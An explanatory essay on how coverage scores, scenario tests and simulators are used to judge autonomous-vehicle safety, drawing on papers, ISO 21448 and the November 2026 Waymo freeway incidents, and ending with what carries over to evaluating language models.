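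Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, score recorded driving against a list of conflicts, which are situations with a raised risk of a crash. The list comes from a large US study of human drivers, and the team used 68 of its types, such as a car turning across another's path. Their 90,000 scenes came from the autonomous vehicles of the company Nuro and lasted 5 to 15 seconds each. The labelling had three stages:

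1. A mostly automated tool labelled 10,000 scenes.
2. The team trained a model that reads images and text on 8,000 of these, and that model labelled the other 80,000 scenes.
3. A much smaller model, SCOUT, learned to predict those labels from data that the vehicle's own software had already computed.

SCOUT takes about 7 seconds per scene, compared with 69 seconds for the larger model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person. On 2,000 scenes from the first stage, SCOUT had an F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels, of 0.80 out of 1, and the larger model scored 0.84. Yildiz and colleagues treat the first-stage labels as human labels, but these scores mainly measure agreement with an automated tool.

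An average of 0.80 could also hide errors on the rarest conflicts. If a type never occurs in the 90,000 scenes but SCOUT wrongly reports it once in every 10,000, SCOUT will report about nine cases and the type will count as covered. The 68 types also leave out conflicts that involve only one vehicle, such as running off the road. A type counts as covered when the vehicle has met it, even if the vehicle responded unsafely.

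Generated scenes raise another problem, because a tester may not get the scene they asked for. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, a paper from August, therefore separate three sets: the conditions that the tester requested, those that appeared in the simulation, and those for which the simulation gave valid evidence. Two scores follow:

realised coverage = requested conditions that appeared ÷ all requested conditions

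valid coverage = requested conditions with valid evidence ÷ all requested conditions.

If a tester requests 20 conditions, and 16 appear and 12 of those give valid evidence, the scores are 16/20 (80%) and 12/20 (60%). If the tester requests a pedestrian on a rainy night but gets cars in daylight, that test raises neither score.

Cui and colleagues requested 360 runs of two driving programs in a simulator that generates camera images. The simulator completed 304 (84%). For one program, it completed 84 of 90 runs lasting 5 seconds but only 58 of 90 lasting 7.5 seconds. An incomplete run is a failure of the test setup, not evidence that the program drives badly.

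WM-Cov also proposes stopping tests once new runs add little coverage and few new types of failure, and the estimated failure rate is precise enough. In one demonstration, a simplified version of this rule ended testing after 66 runs. Even if those runs had been sampled at random, a type of failure that occurs in 1% of runs would have had a 52% chance of never appearing.

### Hazards that nobody has listed

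The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Developers test the scenario and reduce the risk | Developers confirm that the vehicle copes |
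| Unknown | Developers search for such scenarios and try to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low | No action needed |

A coverage score doesn't account for unknown hazardous scenarios, because it is the share of listed scenarios that the tests reached. If a developer lists 200 hazardous scenarios and tests them all, coverage is 100% whether 5 or 500 others exist. When someone discovers another and adds it to the list, the score falls to 99.5%, even though the developer now knows more.

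Representative driving can put an upper limit on how often such scenarios arise, even though it cannot count them. If no new kind of hazard appears in 100,000 miles, the rule of three puts the rate of new hazards below 3 per 100,000 miles. That still allows up to 3,000 in 100 million miles, the distance over which human drivers cause about one death. Most of those hazards might be harmless, but the limit does not rule out a deadly one.

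### The case against relying on scenarios

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* argues that covering every scenario category still leaves the remaining crash risk unknown, so testers have no sound basis for deciding when to stop. The categories are also partly arbitrary, because testers must divide continuous quantities such as distance into bands. The paper also disputes the assumption that scenario tests always find more important faults than ordinary driving does.

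Its model compares two ways to use 10,000 tests. A developer can define 100 kinds of scenario and run 100 tests of each, or sample situations as they occur in real driving. Suppose that in one of the 100 kinds, a fault causes a crash in 1% of cases.

| Share of real driving that the faulty kind makes up | Chance that scenario testing finds the fault | Chance that representative driving finds it |
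|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 1 in 5 | 63% | Practically 100% |

Scenario testing is better than representative driving when the faulty kind of situation is rarer than average and worse when it is more common. A missed fault also causes many more crashes in a common situation than in a rare one. If developers repair every fault they find, the expected crash rate after scenario testing in the last row is more than 700 times the rate after representative driving in the first row. As with the IBM faults, a large enough difference in severity could reverse that comparison.

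Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, attack a more basic assumption. A coverage score lets one test stand for many similar situations, which makes sense only if the vehicle behaves consistently. They define two kinds of consistency:

- Rationality: a vehicle that passes a dangerous test also passes less dangerous versions of it.
- Determinacy: a vehicle that completes a manoeuvre from one starting point also completes it from any point along the way.

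Li and colleagues tested eight openly available driving programs and found that most lacked rationality and determinacy. A car without rationality might stop for a pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead but hit one who steps out at 25. If it lacks determinacy, it might complete a lane change but fail when the test starts halfway through it. If results also vary between identical runs, a tester who runs a scenario that ends in a crash 30% of the time has a 70% chance of seeing it pass on a single run, and will then mark it as covered.

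They also object to surrogate measures of danger, such as time to collision, because an inferred risk is different from an observed failure. In the earlier cut-in, where the time to collision was 1.2 seconds, slowing by 6 m/s every second led to a crash. Slowing by 8 m/s every second would have avoided it, with less than a metre to spare. The time to collision at the cut-in is the same in both runs, so searching only for low values may collect alarming situations that the vehicle handles well.

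A simulated crash may reveal little about a driving system. Some methods create situations in which no vehicle with normal brakes could avoid crashing, so even good systems fail. Other tests are too easy to be informative. If the light stays green, a car that drives through may have judged the situation correctly or may have ignored the light.

Li and colleagues limit their analysis to normal operating conditions, in which other road users obey the rules and there are no temporary construction sites. This makes it clearer what counts as a fair test, but it leaves out situations that vehicles meet on real roads.

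### What scenario testers can answer

The industry's main reply is that driving billions of miles costs too much and puts the public at risk. Kalra and Paddock themselves recommended simulation and scenario tests to supplement road driving. A developer can also rerun a scenario suite on every new software version, whereas road miles accumulate under many versions. Another argument for scenario tests is that they are much better at finding faults in rare situations, as the first row of the table above shows.

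Developers can also set a fairer pass mark. Waymo judges how well its cars avoid collisions by comparing them with an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, so a crash that such a driver could not have avoided need not count as a failure. To decide whether to release software, Waymo prepares a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is reasonable, rather than relying on road statistics alone. It uses the road record as a later check.

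A developer can calculate an overall crash rate from scenario results if it knows how common each kind of scenario is. Suppose cut-ins make up 2% of situations and lead to a crash once in 100,000 times, while pedestrians stepping out at night make up 0.1% and lead to a crash once in 1,000 times. The pedestrian scenarios contribute five times as much to the overall rate as the cut-ins. Within each kind of scenario, the developer must also sample tests at their natural frequencies or weight the results to correct for the difference, as Feng and colleagues did with their hostile traffic.

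These replies justify scenario testing as a way to find faults and compare versions. Converting a coverage score into a crash rate still requires those frequencies. The replies' only answer to Li and colleagues' objection about inconsistent vehicles is to run each scenario many times with small changes. Li and colleagues would prefer that developers make the vehicle consistent by design, so that fewer tests are enough.

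### How far simulators differ from roads

All of these calculations also depend on the simulator. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* attributes the difference between a simulated failure rate and one measured on the road to chance variation in each sample and bias in the simulator. Running more tests reduces the chance variation but not the bias.

In the paper's invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The rates differ by 1.15 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.88, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The simulator still fails the paper's proposed check, because the developer cannot be 95% confident that the true rates are within two percentage points of each other.

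Passing the check would not prove much about severe failures. The simulated and real near-miss rates can match even if the near misses happen in different situations. Crashes are so rare that 500 road scenarios will usually contain none, so a simulator in which cars never crashed would match the road's crash count exactly. Measuring a simulator's bias in estimating death rates would require hundreds of millions of miles of real driving, which simulation was meant to avoid.

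Researchers can more easily measure errors visible inside the simulation. Cui and colleagues examined 1,219 events from a traffic simulator, most of them hard braking and the rest collisions. They judged 690 (57%) to be artifacts, such as an emergency stop caused by a gap in the map. They classed 230 as valid failures and the remaining 299 as dangerous situations without a confirmed failure. They then compared rules for choosing 100 of these events for a report.

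| Rule for choosing | Coverage score | Valid failures | Artifacts or other invalid events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widest coverage | 0.24 | 17 | 58 |
| Highest risk | 0.09 | 100 | 0 |
| WM-Cov's combined score | 0.23 | 99 | 0 |

When events were chosen for coverage alone, more than half of those reported were artifacts that could not happen on a road. The combined score avoided these largely because it subtracts points for signs of an artifact. The number of distinct failures is uncertain. Two sets of labels for 141 events agreed exactly on only 41% of them, mainly because they differed on which events were duplicates. They did agree on which events were artifacts.

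This experiment measured false alarms, which waste effort but rarely hurt anyone. A simulator that omits real hazards is more dangerous. For example, the driving world models Vista and GEM generated safe endings for footage of real collisions. Counting artifacts cannot reveal this error because the simulation contains no crash to examine.

### Three cars in a construction closure

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless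 freeway rides in all its markets. The company said the construction incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

Waymo already knew about the weakness. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, after its software repeatedly failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in April and May. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. In ISO 21448's terms, the scenario had moved from unknown to known, but the corrective measures did not remove the hazard.

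It is unclear from the incidents what Waymo had simulated. The simulations may have omitted the relevant scenarios or made them unrealistic, or a repair may have worked only in some closures.

An injury rate leaves out incidents like those in November. Nobody was hurt, so they would not change the 82% or 95% figure, even if a worker had been standing a few metres from one of the cars. A regulator who looked only at injury crashes would have had no reason to act until someone was hurt. The human benchmark behind those figures also excludes freeways.

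Three cars made the same mistake in the same place. Unlike human drivers, who misread a closure for their own reasons, cars with the same software can all misread it for the same reason. A rare fault can therefore cause several failures in a few minutes, and treating the three cars as independent tests would overstate the evidence.

The department will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that its corrections work. For this hazard, a rate per closure is more useful than a rate per mile. If the cars encountered about 300 different closures and entered none of them, that would show with 95% confidence that they enter fewer than 1 in 100. Some of those closures could be staged or simulated, if they resemble real ones. But roadworks keep changing, so the mix of closures may differ from one year to the next.

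### What carries over to language models

Driving engineers have two main advantages over developers of language models, which are public records of where people drive and crash, and physical measures of severity. Waymo, for example, estimates each vehicle's change in speed during a collision, and in 41% of the crashes it analysed this way, the largest change was less than 1 mile per hour. Developers of language models have the advantage that they can replay a real conversation word for word, as OpenAI's Deployment Simulation does, whereas a driving simulator has to imitate light, tyres and other people's reactions.

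| | Driving | Language models | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage distribution | Traffic and crash records show how often people drive in each area, though less is known about time of day and specific situations | Companies hold private logs, and new features or users can quickly change what people ask | Weighting results by frequency, wherever someone has measured the frequencies |
| Severity | Testers can measure impact speed, airbag deployment and injuries | Harm often depends on what a user does with an answer, so a judge has to predict it | Counting severe failures separately, but not the physical measures |
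| Simulator fidelity | Sensors, vehicle physics and other road users all have to be realistic | Text is easy to copy, but tools and users' later replies are not, and a model may recognise a test | Comparing simulated rates with real ones after release |
| Size and form of the input space | Very large, but physics limits it, and testers can change speeds and gaps in small steps | Practically unlimited, and a small change in wording can greatly change the result | Importance sampling where the probabilities are known; gradual searches only where failures have milder forms |
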